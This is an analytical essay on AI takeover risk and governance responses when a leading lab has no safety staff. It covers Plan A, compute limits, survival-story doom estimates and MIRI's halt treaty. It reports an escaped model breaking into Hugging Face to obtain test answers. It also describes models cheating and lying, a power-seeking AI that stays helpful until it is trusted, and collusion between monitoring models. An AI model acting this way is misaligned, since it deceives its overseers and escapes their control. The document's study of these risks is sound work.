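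Chip tracking needs less from the leading company than any other measure these planners favour. An intelligence agency that knows where the chips are can tell whether anyone is assembling a secret AI project. In *Introducing Plan A*, Alexander explains that most chips are in data centres too big to hide, and that investigators could trace the rest through the customer records of companies like Nvidia and TSMC. The team estimates that this would find 98.5% of existing chips, and that a secret project with the remaining 1.5% would need more than a decade to reach a decisive advantage. Tracking doesn't slow the leader by itself, but it makes a slowdown easier to agree to because each government can be more confident that the other isn't cheating.

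Verification devices show what the chips are doing. One kind is a retrofit kit that lets a data centre keep answering customers' questions but makes it very inefficient for training new models, for example by limiting how fast the chips can exchange data. Kokotajlo estimates that developing and making the first devices would cost single-digit billions of dollars, plus perhaps 0.1% to 1% of the cost of each new data centre. A deal could start without the devices, since inspectors can unplug the chips and check by touch that they are cold, but customers would lose the service those chips provide, possibly for six to eighteen months. Hardware engineers outside the AI companies can build the devices now. Installing them requires access to the data centres, which a government can order even if nobody at the company cares about misalignment.

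Officials need technical expertise to use any of this well. Kokotajlo wants agencies that can test models, judge companies' safety arguments and forecast where the technology is going. IFP, a Washington think tank, recommends that Congress give the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, the government's AI testing body, at least $84 million a year and let it advise senior officials directly. Outsiders can lobby for this funding and take jobs in these agencies. Government experts would still need access to the leading company's unreleased models, which may be more capable than anything on the market.

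Limits on research compute constrain the company itself. The AI Futures Project's *How to pace the US frontier* suggests making each company use at least 70% of its computing power to serve customers and at least 25% for safety research whose code and results it publishes, which would leave at most 5% for making models more capable. The publication requirement is meant to stop cheating, because a company that used the safety share to improve its models would be using its own computing power on improvements that its competitors could also use.

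These limits could work at a company without safety staff, because auditors with extensive access don't need the company's goodwill to check where its computing power goes. But 25% of a big company's chips won't produce much safety research if nobody there knows how to do it. The proposal also lets companies donate the safety share to outside nonprofits. In this tier, that option would matter more than the rest of the safety requirement, because it would give outside researchers far more computing power than they could buy.

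Another option is to ban companies from using an AI model for AI research until about nine months after it finishes training. This would delay when AI systems could sabotage research or train their successors to share their goals. Auditors would have to judge which of a model's activities count as AI research, which the project thinks is doable with some practice.

Under the project's more demanding ideal, independent assessors would estimate the risk of catastrophe from each company's work, and the government would set a maximum. As an example, the project supposes that a full-speed race carries a 75% risk of takeover and that regulation could reduce it to about 40% while keeping the US ahead of China. With three leading companies, this means allowing each a risk of roughly 1% per month, for a combined risk of 40% after about 17 months (1 − 0.99⁵¹ ≈ 0.40).

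A company would struggle to stay under even this very high limit without people who plan for bad surprises and have the authority to withdraw a dangerous model. So a risk limit would either stop a company without safety staff from continuing or force it to hire some, which would take it out of the tier. A risk limit is less crude than a compute limit but easier to manipulate, because it depends entirely on the assessors' judgement. Companies will press assessors to find less risk, and a hostile government could use them to punish a company it dislikes.

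Whistleblower protection helps outsiders find out more about a company, but unlike chip tracking, it depends on an insider who is willing to talk. According to the project, interviews with whistleblowers might be enough to check that a company is obeying its compute limits if the penalties are harsh enough. An ordinary engineer could report a breach of those limits, but it is less clear that one would recognise early signs that a model was hiding its goals. In this tier, nobody at the company has the job of looking for those signs.

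Public evidence of risk is the most direct way to change political will. Outsiders can study released models and publicise what they find, and they sometimes learn of an incident without the company's help. According to 80,000 Hours, Hugging Face detected the July attack and notified OpenAI. But OpenAI held the details, and Kokotajlo complained that it was releasing them a few at a time. The project wants companies to share information about safety incidents, and about whether they have trained models to appear safer than they are. A law could require a company without safety staff to hand over its records, but if nobody had tested for a risk, there would be no test results to disclose.

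### Comparing a political campaign with safety research

A calculation shows how an outsider might choose between political work and research. Suppose a race is 70% likely and carries a 60% risk of catastrophe, while a deal carries a 15% risk. The 15% is Kokotajlo's figure for catastrophe under Plan A, and the other numbers are illustrative.

A campaign moves 2 percentage points of probability from the race to the deal. This lowers total risk by 0.9 points:

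0.02 × (60% − 15%) = 0.9 points

A research project instead reduces the risk in a race from 60% to 59%. It helps only if the race happens, so it lowers total risk by 0.7 points:

0.70 × (60% − 59%) = 0.7 points

The campaign does slightly better with these inputs, but changing just one of them can reverse the result.

| Inputs | Reduction from campaign | Reduction from research |
|---|---|---|
| As above | 0.9 points | 0.7 points |
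| A deal carries a 30% risk | 0.6 points | 0.7 points |
| The campaign has a one-in-four chance of moving 2 points the wrong way | 0.45 points | 0.7 points |
| A race is 95% likely | 0.9 points | 0.95 points |
| Research reduces race risk by 2 points | 0.9 points | 1.4 points |
| Research would reduce race risk by 1 point, but has only a one-in-five chance of adoption | 0.9 points | 0.14 points |

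With the other inputs unchanged, the campaign ranks higher if it shifts the probability by at least 1.6 percentage points, or if the risk under a deal is below 25%. The AI 2040 team's estimates of takeover risk under Plan A range from 19% to 30%, so its members could disagree about the ranking even if they agreed on everything else.

As with the tiers, some of the 45-point gap in risk between a race and a deal probably exists because worlds in which governments make deals are safer in other ways too, so a campaign that turned a race into a deal might reduce the risk by less than 45 points.

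The adoption row matters most for the no-safety-staff tier. A campaign, unlike exportable research, doesn't depend on anyone at the leading company adopting it. But officials are probably harder to persuade in that tier, so 2 points may be too optimistic there.

Two points is a large change under any scenario. By the Lawfare host's figures, the Hugging Face incident, a major cyberattack by an escaped AI model, moved Kokotajlo's estimate for Plan A by 3 points. No single campaign group should expect two-thirds of that effect. Assuming that one research project could lower the risk of a race by a whole point is about as generous. Someone choosing a career would have to scale both numbers down, and the choice depends on which one shrinks more per person or per dollar.

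A campaign could also do harm, because persuading policymakers that there is a race with China, but not that AI is dangerous, would make a deal less likely. The AI researcher Richard Ngo has criticised AI 2040 for reinforcing the idea of that race, when it might be better to deny that anyone can win a race to build systems they can't control. Kokotajlo said Ngo may be right, but defended the framing as a way to start from what policymakers already believe.

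Outsiders can also pursue smaller goals than a deal, such as domestic regulation. In the project's example, regulation lowers the risk from 75% to 40%, so moving 2 points of probability from an unregulated race to a regulated one lowers total risk by 0.7 points. The campaign for a deal lowers it by more, but regulation requires only one government to act.

### Whether political will can rise in time

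In AI 2040, the deal with China begins in 2029, a year before superintelligence would otherwise arrive. By Kokotajlo's own forecast, the deal has an even chance of coming too late to stop companies from fully automating AI research, which is the step it most needs to prevent.

A reader who commented on the AI Futures Project's launch post raised a related objection, that the scenario seems to assume political leaders will see AI and its connection with China as safety researchers do by 2028. The reader thinks most politicians treat AI and China as separate issues and find superintelligence absurd. If voters do become frightened, candidates might compete to offer the simplest answer, which could be for the government to take over the AI companies. Political will would then have risen without producing anything like Plan A.

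Kokotajlo responds to doubts about feasibility by saying that nobody knows what will be possible. He says people in Washington understand what is feasible now but are bad at predicting what will be feasible in a few years, after AI has changed the situation. He has seen governments do the exact opposite of what they had said two years earlier. This is a fair reply to anyone who is sure a deal can't happen, but it doesn't show that the change will come early enough. In the tabletop exercises, leaders often did reverse course and try to shut everything down, but typically after an AI system had escaped from a data centre, when it was usually too late.

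He now wishes the scenario had shown the US regulating its own companies first and then inviting China to do the same. The US would look more serious in negotiations if it had already made some sacrifices, and it would have some protection even if a breakthrough came during the talks.

The usual objection is that China would overtake a country that slowed down alone. The AI Futures Project estimates that China would need about a year to catch up if US companies stopped completely. Part of China's progress comes from copying American models and methods, so that progress would slow too. A year is much less than Kokotajlo thinks alignment needs, but longer than the few months he thinks the US could give up in an ordinary race.

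The project's members think the US could order a temporary pause today, with almost no preparation. Some of them think aggressive limits this early would clearly be a good idea, while others expect little or no benefit. They all support trying moderate limits now, so that auditors and officials get some practice before they need to impose strict ones. They suggest starting with a requirement to spend 5% to 20% of computing power on published safety research.

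## The view that humanity may survive with little deliberate safety work

Holden Karnofsky, who cofounded the grant-maker Open Philanthropy and now works at Anthropic, thinks the world could avoid an AI takeover even if political will never increases. In a July 2025 interview with 80,000 Hours, *Holden Karnofsky on dozens of opportunities to make AI safer*, he rated humanity's handling of advanced AI close to 0 out of 10 but still thought things would probably turn out well. If he is right, the world might survive even if the leading company has no safety staff, for reasons that have little to do with planning.

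### What Karnofsky assumes

Karnofsky first made the argument a few years before the interview. He assumed that the communities and research fields concerned with existential risk from misaligned AI would gain essentially no size or influence from then on, and would produce no highly surprising research. On those assumptions, he gave humanity a "nontrivial" chance of avoiding takeover, meaning more than 10%. That figure is a minimum, and it doesn't account for dangers other than takeover.

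Karnofsky's case is less bleak than the no-safety-staff tier, because the safety field would still exist even if it stopped growing, and the careful people already working at AI companies would still be there. In the interview he also pictured the most successful companies taking at least modest precautions. He hoped less responsible companies would be some way behind, because "if they're not, then we do have a problem". In the no-safety-staff tier, a less responsible company is in the lead.

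He starts with AI at roughly human level, where he thinks misalignment might be easy to avoid, though it might also be extremely hard. A system that learns mostly by predicting human text may pick up a concept like "do what the supervisor is hoping for", and a little training by reward might then be enough to make it act on that concept. The danger grows if the company lets the system work unsupervised for long stretches and rewards only the result, since deceiving the supervisor can then increase its reward. But even a system with some bad aims might do useful work, as many people with bad aims do, if it isn't determined to gain power or has no realistic way to do so.

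People would then use these systems to prepare for superintelligence. In a few months, huge numbers of fast AI workers could do thousands or even millions of person-years of research. They might find an alignment method that takes few resources and keeps working as systems improve, demonstrate the danger so clearly that governments act, or improve computer security enough to contain very capable AI.

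Somebody has to assign the AI workers to these jobs, and a careless leading company would more likely have them build better models. A careful rival could use its own systems for safety research, but only if it is close behind. If the leader takes three months to get from human-level AI to superintelligence and the rival is four months behind, the rival gets its first human-level AI researchers a month after the leader has superintelligence.

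Karnofsky considered three objections to his argument:

- AI might go from human level to far beyond it too quickly for anyone to use the time.
- Human-level ability might bring ambitious, misaligned goals with it.
- A few misaligned systems might do more damage than a much larger number of aligned ones could prevent.

He thought each was plausible but less than 50% likely. This is only limited reassurance, because any one of them could undermine the argument. If each had a 40% chance of being right, independently of the others, there would be a 78% chance that at least one was right (1 − 0.6³ ≈ 0.78). The chance of takeover would be lower, because humanity might survive a fast transition or a few dangerous systems.

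### Why he later became more hopeful

80,000 Hours summarises Karnofsky's 2025 view as roughly even odds of things going well if humanity stays reckless. This can't be compared directly with the earlier 10%, which was a minimum estimate for avoiding takeover, a different outcome from things "going well". He did say that he had become more hopeful about the technology and more disappointed with politics.

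Part of the reason was that AI had not gone quickly past human level. For about two and a half years, researchers had had access to systems capable enough to be worth studying but too weak to take over. Karnofsky had also expected companies to give AI systems open-ended goals, such as making money over a long period, and to reward whatever worked. Instead, companies had got surprisingly far by training AI on short, well-defined tasks like coding. A system trained this way may learn to cheat, but it gets little practice at deceiving people to accumulate power.

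Karnofsky isn't confident that this will last, and Kokotajlo expects companies to move on to exactly the kind of task that worries him. The Hugging Face break-in partly supports Karnofsky's view, because the model seems to have broken in only to get test answers. It also suggests that a system can do serious damage without seeking power.

Karnofsky has an interest in believing that a race is survivable. He acknowledges that he has a large financial stake in Anthropic through his wife, who cofounded the company and is its president. But he also says he sees no way to reduce the risk to a low level without government policy, which is an inconvenient view for someone defending a race.

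### Which of his measures outsiders can take

Karnofsky has named four kinds of work that would improve the odds: alignment research, standards and monitoring, a successful but careful AI company, and information security. He believes each can help even if people badly neglect the others.

**Alignment research** is open to outsiders, though a leading company without safety staff may never adopt their methods. Evidence of hidden misbehavior would still be useful. Karnofsky imagines researchers finding a model that misbehaved and seemed to be fixed by further training, then examining its internal workings and discovering that it was checking each situation for a chance to misbehave in secret. Outsiders could look for this in models whose internals are public, and a clear case might persuade a government even if the leading company ignored it.

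Outsiders can also work on **standards and monitoring** by writing standards, auditing companies and campaigning for both. In Karnofsky's early version, several companies would promise not to deploy or scale up an AI system with certain dangerous abilities unless they could give strong assurances about its security and alignment. Other companies would join to protect their reputations, and governments might later turn the promises into law. He now prefers aspirational goals to promises this specific. According to *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, a critical commentary from 2026, Anthropic dropped many of its commitments, including one not to go ahead if doing so would be dangerous. Karnofsky advocated the change. If a company with many safety staff finds such a promise too hard to keep under competition, a careless leading company is unlikely to make one voluntarily.

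A careful company that isn't the leader counts as an outsider. It can publish evidence and try out cheap safeguards that others might copy. But the biggest benefit Karnofsky describes comes from a careful company being several months ahead, and in this tier a different company is ahead.

**Information security** is mostly work for company insiders, although a government could help. Better security would make it harder for criminals or foreign states to steal the leading company's AI, but would do much less to limit how the company itself uses the AI.

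The AI theorist Eliezer Yudkowsky, who expects misaligned AI to kill everyone, thinks the chance of success follows an S-shaped curve and humanity is near the bottom, where the curve is almost flat. He therefore rejects the idea that every bit of effort helps. On a standard logistic curve, a step that would raise a 50% chance of survival to 73% would raise a 0.25% chance to only 0.67%. If he is right, losing the leading company's safety staff would hardly change the odds, because they were already close to zero. Karnofsky says he has tried hard to understand this view and failed. He thinks it assumes that an AI system will ruthlessly maximise something, whereas he can imagine systems with a jumble of drives, like people.

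### Four ways to survive

*AI Survival Stories* (2025), by the philosophers Cappelen, Goldstein and Hawthorne, starts from an argument with two premises: AI systems will become extremely powerful, and if they do, they will destroy humanity. Anyone who expects humanity to survive has to say which premise is false and why. The philosophers find four main answers, which they call survival stories, and treat them as layers of protection, any one of which is enough for humanity to survive if it holds.

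In the **technical plateau** story, scientific barriers stop AI from becoming powerful enough to destroy humanity, even if no company has safety staff. The philosophers doubt this will happen, given the money and talent going into AI and the possibility that AI systems will improve their successors. Even human-level systems might be dangerous enough to destroy humanity if millions of them controlled weapons and factories. However, the philosophers are considering the next few thousand years. They wouldn't count a barrier that lasted 30 years as a plateau, but it would give a careless company plenty of time to hire safety staff or lose its lead.

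In the **cultural plateau** story, humanity bans research into advanced AI. This doesn't require safety staff at the leading company either, since the people who must agree to a ban are mostly in governments. They would have to believe AI is extremely dangerous, decide the danger outweighs the benefits, and coordinate with their rivals.

The philosophers think an accident is one of the likelier ways to bring about a ban on AI development, so safety staff could make a ban less likely by preventing accidents. In one of their scenarios, a safeguard stops an AI system from destroying a small city in 2030. Because nothing terrible happens, nobody halts development, and in 2040 a stronger system gets past the safeguard and destroys humanity. Without safety staff, a company might have the accident in 2030 and frighten the world into a ban. But the philosophers add that this would work only if people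 blamed AI itself and did not believe a small fix would prevent another accident. A company where nobody studies misalignment might well treat the accident as a bug, patch it and continue development.

In the **alignment** story, AI becomes extremely powerful but its goals give it no reason to destroy humanity, perhaps because it is interested only in obscure mathematics. Safety staff are essential if harmless goals take deliberate work, but not if such goals arise by luck or from ordinary training. One of the philosophers' objections is that even if luck produced a powerful system that harmlessly flew off into space, companies would build another that was more useful to them.

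The **oversight** story depends most on safety staff. It requires people to detect every system that is set on destroying humanity and disable it in time. The philosophers consider this very hard over long periods because small risks accumulate. A hypothetical risk of 0.1% a year adds up to about 63% over a thousand years. The overseers needn't work for the leading company, but they would need access to its unreleased systems.

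### From stories to a probability of doom

To estimate the chance of doom, Cappelen and colleagues multiply the chances that the layers fail, each on the assumption that the earlier ones have failed:

P(doom) = P(no technical plateau) × P(no ban, given no technical plateau) × P(alignment fails, given neither plateau) × P(oversight fails, given that all the others have failed)

They try this with several imaginary forecasters. The middle columns show the chance that each story succeeds if the earlier ones fail.

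| Forecaster | Technical plateau | Ban | Alignment | Oversight | Doom |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Strong optimist | 90% | 90% | 90% | 90% | 0.01% |
| Moderate optimist | 50% | 50% | 50% | 50% | 6.25% |
| Alignment fan | 10% | 20% | 50% | 40% | 21.6% |
| Cultural plateau fan | 5% | 30% | 20% | 10% | 47.9% |
| Pessimist | 10% | 10% | 10% | 10% | 65.6% |

The philosophers also describe a hesitant pessimist who gives each story a 5% to 25% chance. They calculate that this implies a roughly 24% to 81% chance of doom, but the lower figure should be about 32% (0.75⁴ ≈ 0.32).

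The philosophers conclude that the chance of doom is significant, "say at least 5%". Someone who thinks there is an 80% chance that a plateau of either kind will save humanity must still give alignment and oversight together a 75% chance of success to keep the chance of doom down to 5% (0.20 × 0.25 = 0.05). The philosophers consider the strong optimist's numbers unreasonable given the problems with each story. That seems fair, but the 5% is a judgement about which inputs are reasonable, and the multiplication does not support it.

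Their definition of "doom" covers extinction, a drastic and lasting fall in population, and a loss of autonomy so complete that people can no longer make meaningful choices. It excludes a world in which AI systems hold political control but let people run their private lives. That would still be a takeover, so the chance of takeover could be much higher than the chance of doom.

None of the forecasters is imagining a leading company without safety staff, but the method could apply to one, as an invented example shows. Suppose the four stories, in the same order, have chances of 10%, 10%, 30% and 20% of coming true, each assuming the earlier ones fail. The chance of doom is then about 45% (0.9 × 0.9 × 0.7 × 0.8). If losing the safety staff cuts the chance that oversight works from 20% to 5%, the chance of doom rises to about 54% (0.9 × 0.9 × 0.7 × 0.95).

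Losing safety staff may weaken alignment as well as oversight. If the chance of harmless goals also falls from 30% to 20%, the chance of doom rises to about 62%. But a careless company might also cause an accident that leads to a ban. With alignment back at 30% and oversight at 5%, the chance of a ban would have to rise from 10% to about 24% to return the chance of doom to 45%. That is a lot to expect, since humanity would also have to survive the accident.

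### Failures that come together

The method accounts for links between the layers only if the forecaster includes them in the estimates. A forecaster can easily estimate how likely oversight is to work in general and forget to lower that figure for worlds in which alignment has already failed.

Suppose AI is equally likely to be easy or hard to manage. In the easy case, alignment has a 55% chance of working and oversight has a 35% chance. In the hard case, each has a 5% chance. The averages are still 30% and 20%. But if alignment fails, AI is probably hard to manage, so oversight has only about a 15% chance of working. With the two plateau chances unchanged, the chance of doom rises from 45% to about 48%.

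Cappelen and colleagues say that the challenges facing each survival story are structurally independent, but concede that alignment and oversight overlap somewhat, because an AI system in conflict with humanity will resist being monitored. Safety staff create another link, because the evidence they gather can help with both oversight and a ban, and losing it could lower the chances of both succeeding.

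Boaz Barak's *It's 2030 and we fucked up. How did it happen?* (2026) describes a chain of failures that the four layers don't capture well. Barak, a computer scientist at Harvard and OpenAI, thinks that if the arrival of advanced AI goes badly, the most likely cause is a "hot mess" of several problems. In his example, the public blames AI for job losses, and terrorists then use it in an attack that is serious but not catastrophic. The US government panics and restricts new models to national security and the companies' own research. China starts a secret programme, each side fears the other, and one is tempted to strike first. In this scenario, an alarming incident leads to restrictions that make the research secret instead of stopping it. A forecaster who assumes that every frightening accident makes a useful ban more likely would miss this possibility.

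### Whether commercial pressure can replace safety staff

A company that doesn't care about misalignment still wants to satisfy customers, who dislike coding assistants that fake their results, and to avoid being sued over its chatbot. Karnofsky expected motives like these to lead companies to give more accurate feedback during training, try hard to provoke bad behaviour before launch, and perhaps have AI systems check each other's work. So a company without safety staff might still have a fair number of safeguards.

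Barak gives a reason to think ordinary safeguards could be quite effective. He believes current models show "bounded misalignment", meaning that a model may cheat at a task, or pursue it so eagerly that it ignores common sense, but doesn't pretend to do the task while secretly working towards something unrelated. If so, a company can use one model to monitor another without much fear that they will collude, and more monitoring will catch more failures. Barak is optimistic that developers can reduce misalignment as AI becomes more capable, and thinks this depends more on "execution and investment" than on new discoveries.

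A company without safety staff is especially unlikely to supply execution and investment. Barak expects misalignment to grow or shrink as AI takes over more of AI research, since it would be a fluke if it stayed level. If nobody measures it, the company won't know which is happening. He also accepts that scheming could emerge in more capable models, and wants developers to monitor for it throughout training, starting before models become good at hiding it. A product team has little reason to look for scheming if no customer has reported it.

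Karnofsky's account of how a takeover might begin is hard to reconcile with much faith that the market will make AI safe. Like Kokotajlo, he worries about hidden failures. He told 80,000 Hours that an AI system that wanted power might do best by being helpful until people had put it in charge of almost everything. Such a system would sell well, so commercial pressure alone probably wouldn't lead a company to fix it.

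Commercial testing may even make such a system look safer than it is. Suppose a model has 90 faults that customers would notice and 10 that they wouldn't, and testing removes 90% of the noticeable faults but only 10% of the others, leaving nine of each. Complaints fall by 90% and the company trusts the model with more important work, although testing has removed only one of the hidden faults.

Companies have little incentive to fix even some of the faults they could find. Barak points out that software developers gain directly from new features, while a security bug does them no harm until someone exploits it, and even then the harm often falls on other people. An AI takeover is an extreme version of the same problem. The company keeps the profits from moving fast while everyone shares the risk, and after a takeover no customer can switch to a safer supplier.

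Market pressure also depends on having customers, but a company can use its best model for its own research before selling it, or never sell it. Barak warns that closed settings like this leave more room for silent failures than a public release with millions of users. Handoff would also happen in these settings, so the market may have the least influence over the systems that matter most.

Barak thinks a good outcome is more likely than not, but he also calls for better technical safety work, so his optimism doesn't extend to a leading company that does none. In the invented calculation, oversight matters less than whether the AI's goals are harmless. The chance of doom is about 48% if commercial safeguards keep the chance of successful oversight at 15%, and about 57% if they achieve nothing. Raising the chance of harmless goals from 30% to 60% would lower the chance of doom to about 31%,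 even with oversight at only 5%. Someone who shares Karnofsky's hope that humanity could survive a careless leading company is therefore relying mostly on ordinary training to produce AI systems with harmless goals.

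## The view that only halting development gives acceptable odds

Researchers at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a nonprofit, don't expect ordinary training to give an AI harmless goals. They also doubt that extra care inside a company racing to build advanced AI would help much. If they are right, a leading company with ten safety staff is hardly safer than one with none, and outsiders should try to stop the race.

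### Four ways governments could respond

In *AI Governance to Avoid Extinction*, Barnett and Scher (2025) compare four responses to advanced AI and rate the dangers of each. They work on MIRI's technical governance team and speak for it, not for the whole institute.

| Scenario | What happens | Loss of control | Misuse | War | Lasting tyranny or bad values |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Off switch and halt | Countries build the means to stop dangerous AI work everywhere, then use them | Low | Low | Low | Medium |
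| US national project | The US government races to superintelligence and tries to control AI worldwide | High | Low | High | High |
| Light touch | Companies carry on with little government interference, much as they do now | High | High | Medium | Medium |
| Threat of sabotage | The US and China keep progress slow by threatening each other's projects | Medium | Low | High | Medium |

A company without safety staff best fits the light-touch scenario, where chief executives and boards make the decisions. Barnett and Scher consider every scenario except the halt unacceptably dangerous. Their reasons include war as well as takeover. They rate the threat-of-sabotage scenario as medium risk for loss of control but high risk for war.

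The ratings are judgements, and "high" could mean 40% or 95%. The value of safety staff depends heavily on which. The "low" rating for a halt applies only if governments agree to one.

Barnett and Scher accept that governments aren't ready to halt AI development now, so they first ask for an "off switch", meaning the laws, institutions and technical tools for shutting down dangerous AI projects worldwide. Governments could build one without agreeing on how likely an AI takeover is, because it would also help against terrorists who use AI.

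### What a halt would ban

*An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*, by Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, describes a treaty that the US and China would lead. It would ban anyone from training a model with more than 10²⁴ calculations. Training runs between 10²² and 10²⁴ would need approval and monitoring, and smaller ones would need neither. DeepSeek-R1, a Chinese model from early 2025, took about 4 × 10²⁴, so a new run of that size would be illegal. People could keep using existing models.

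The treaty would require anyone with more computing power than 16 H100 chips, which cost about $500,000 in 2025, to keep it in a monitored facility. It would also restrict research that makes general AI more capable. The treaty might last for decades, until researchers had a long track record of solving alignment problems.

Every country would have to comply, because a partial halt gains little time. Scher and colleagues think the US would gain about six months by pausing alone, roughly half the AI Futures Project's estimate. A US–China deal that nobody enforced in other countries might gain a couple of years.

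Like the AI Futures Project's compute limits, the treaty wouldn't depend on the company's goodwill or on anyone there understanding misalignment.

### Why safety staff might change so little

MIRI's researchers start from the premise that nobody knows how to give a superintelligence the goals its developers want. Developers produce a model's behaviour through training, which adjusts hundreds of billions of numbers or more, instead of writing it line by line. Nobody can reliably read the model's goals from those numbers. Scher and colleagues point out that companies still haven't solved much easier problems, such as stopping users from tricking models into breaking their rules, or stopping models from cheating on tasks and lying about it. These failures are good evidence that developers lack precise control, but weaker evidence about takeover, since a model that falls for a trick isn't necessarily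 pursuing goals of its own.

AI companies hope AI systems will do the alignment research, and Plan A relies on this too. Scher and colleagues concede that it might work if companies were much more cautious than they are today. But early systems may be too weak to solve the problem quickly, and stronger ones are more dangerous if misaligned. The first systems would also have to be honest, as Kokotajlo points out, or at least controllable.

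Nate Soares, also of MIRI, expects people who use AI to work on alignment to settle on wrong answers. *Introduction for and Reactions to Plan A* quotes his comment that the honest answer is probably to back off from superintelligence, and that people are unlikely to listen. A company with no safety staff would presumably be even less likely to listen.

The second premise, which Kokotajlo shares, is that people may not get a chance to correct a failure. An optimist can reply that weaker systems will fail first, as OpenAI's model did when it broke into Hugging Face, and that developers will learn from those failures.

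Barnett and Scher agree that a "warning shot" could lead to a halt, but they note that people draw different conclusions from the same evidence. Like Cappelen and colleagues, they also worry that people will settle for a small fix. Scher and colleagues add that nobody can reliably predict when a model will gain a dangerous ability, so a government that waits for a clear sign may wait too long.

The third premise is that extra effort inside a racing company changes neither of these facts. Barnett and Scher argue that people have to go slowly to notice and solve problems, so racing "sets us up to solve only the easiest problems". If alignment takes 30 years of research, it hardly matters whether ten people or none work on it in the last year before superintelligence.

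The philosopher Will MacAskill disagrees. *A reply to MacAskill on If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* gives his view that takeover risk is high but not extreme, perhaps 1% to 40%, and that many measures would each help a bit. Shlegeris similarly believes that about 40 fairly easy safeguards would together solve much of the problem.

Barnett and Scher list the opposite view, that safety work wouldn't reduce the risk much without a halt, among the assumptions readers may reject. It is the weakest of the three premises, and two of their own remarks count against it. They warn that rushed developers might fail even if alignment turns out to be easy, and in that case ten competent people could be enough to prevent the failure. They also say that a company could switch to seeking a halt if it was careful enough to notice that alignment was hard. Safety staff are the employees most likely to notice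 this, even if they can't fix it.

### How far apart the tiers would be

Neither MIRI paper compares a company that has ten safety staff with one that has none, so the claim that the two are almost equally dangerous is an inference. The inference depends on how high the risk is with safety staff. If a company with safety staff has a 90% risk of causing a takeover, losing that staff can add at most 10 percentage points.

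| Takeover risk with safety staff | Most that losing them could add |
|---|---|
| 98% | 2 points |
| 75% (Lifland's estimate for Plan D) | 25 points |
| 45% (Greenblatt's estimate for Plan D) | 55 points |

These are upper limits, and the real effect is probably much smaller. Still, the level of risk alone guarantees a small gap only if takeover is nearly certain even with the safety staff in place. One commenter in an online discussion of AI 2040 put the chance of extinction or lasting loss of control at 98% if the big companies carry on roughly as they have, but this was a personal estimate, and the commenter didn't show a calculation.

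The argument for a halt doesn't depend on a number like that. Scher and colleagues say even a 10% chance of extinction is unacceptable, and they cite a 2023 survey in which 38% of respondents at top AI conferences thought an extremely bad outcome was at least that likely. But if the risk is only 10%, a safety team that halved it would be very valuable. Someone can believe that only a halt makes the risk acceptable and still want every racing company to have safety staff.

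A member of the AI 2040 team gives estimates in *Five counterintuitive insights from Plan A* that are hard to square with nearly equal tiers. They are for the chance of a great future, which is a stricter standard than avoiding takeover:

- **95%** if governments carry out a ten-year Plan A well
- **50%** if they impose a crude ten-year slowdown, with harsh limits on computing power and no exceptions for safety research
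- **20%** under Plan D, with no slowdown

The first figure assumes good execution, which helps explain why it is much more optimistic than the team's takeover estimates. The gap between a good slowdown and a crude one (45 points) is larger than the gap between a crude one and none (30 points). If these numbers are right, governments would need people who could tell useful safety research from dangerous research even after stopping the race. But all three figures concern government policy, and they don't measure how much a single company's safety staff would change the odds.

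Someone who thinks takeover is nearly certain in any race would want outsiders to work toward a halt and stop trying to get a few people hired at the leading company. Concerned employees would have little reason to stay, as Bengio also advises, unless they could gather evidence that might persuade a government. Someone whose estimate is closer to Greenblatt's has much more to lose by giving up on the company.

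A halt also needs more political will than almost any other plan, and such will is probably scarcest in the no-safety-staff tier. Scher and colleagues admit that the political will for their treaty doesn't exist. They suggest that countries start with transparency and other trust-building steps, and add the more burdensome restrictions later.

### Plan S or Plan A

Plan S, the shutdown option in AI 2040, resembles MIRI's proposal. In the version Lifland finds most appealing, frontier development stops for at least three to five years. Developers then move towards AI at the level of top human experts, and eventually superintelligence, much more slowly than under Plan A.

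Lifland thinks Plan S is a big improvement on Plans B, C and D but worse than Plan A, mainly because the deal might not last. He puts the chance that it collapses or is badly weakened within five years at roughly 35% to 40%. If the deal collapsed after three years, Plan A would have produced a lot of alignment research from improved AI systems, while Plan S would have gained time but much less research. If a collapse were very unlikely, he would consider the two plans close in value and might prefer Plan S.

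Some commenters thought Lifland had the order wrong. One argued that governments would find it easier to forbid new training than to keep judging correctly which systems were safe, and cited cloning as a technology that countries have held back. Lifland accepts that a pause is harder to get wrong. That advantage matters more if the leading company has no safety staff, because under Plan A regulators would have to judge its systems with little competent help from inside the company.

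Kokotajlo went further than Lifland. He told a reader who wanted a blanket ban on new models that the team had included Plan S as a serious proposal and that it "might even be better than Plan A". He didn't withdraw the recommendation of Plan A. 80,000 Hours notes that Plan A also lets the pause continue indefinitely if alignment remains unsolved. Soares doubts Plan A would work as written, but thinks it might produce evidence that convinces leaders to switch to Plan S, which he says "has a shot".

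Another commenter proposed a harsher version of Plan S to deal with the danger of collapse. Governments would destroy many of the chips, the factories that make them and the specialised machines in those factories. The commenter estimated that anyone restarting the race would then need 10 to 20 years to rebuild the industry and train cutting-edge AI again.

A member of the AI 2040 team replied that this might be as good as Plan A or better, but that a secret project with 100,000 hidden chips would have a bigger advantage if everyone else had given up their chips. Scher and colleagues would keep existing chips so that people can go on using current AI and governments are more likely to sign. They acknowledge that this would let a country that broke the treaty move quickly.

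### Whether limits on chips are enough

Researchers keep finding ways to train equally capable models with less computing power. Scher and colleagues cite an estimate that the computing power needed falls by a factor of three each year. At that rate, a model that takes 10²⁴ calculations to train today would take 10²² in a little over four years, and developers could then train it without approval or monitoring. Progress can also come in jumps. The transformer, the design behind today's language models, cut the computing power needed by a factor of about seven.

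This is why their treaty restricts research as well as chips, although they call such restrictions controversial and normally a bad idea. They think enforcement is feasible because only thousands or tens of thousands of people have the skills to do the research. Governments could interview them, protect whistleblowers and gather intelligence.

Plan A would have companies publish their research. The reader who debated Kokotajlo objected that somebody might then discover and publish a method efficient enough to produce superhuman AI on modest hardware. The reader wanted security clearances for advanced AI researchers and criminal penalties for spreading what they learn, and compared this to American secrecy about military radar. Kokotajlo replied that limits on speech would make it harder for the public to judge the risks and companies' claims about safety. He was open to such limits if there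 were political will for them and somebody found a way to reduce that harm.

Plan A tries to slow research. Companies would have less reason to invent a better method if competitors could copy it immediately. According to *Our response to Séb Krier on Plan A*, American and Chinese regulators would also ban egregiously dangerous lines of research and leave the evidence for each ban open to inspection.

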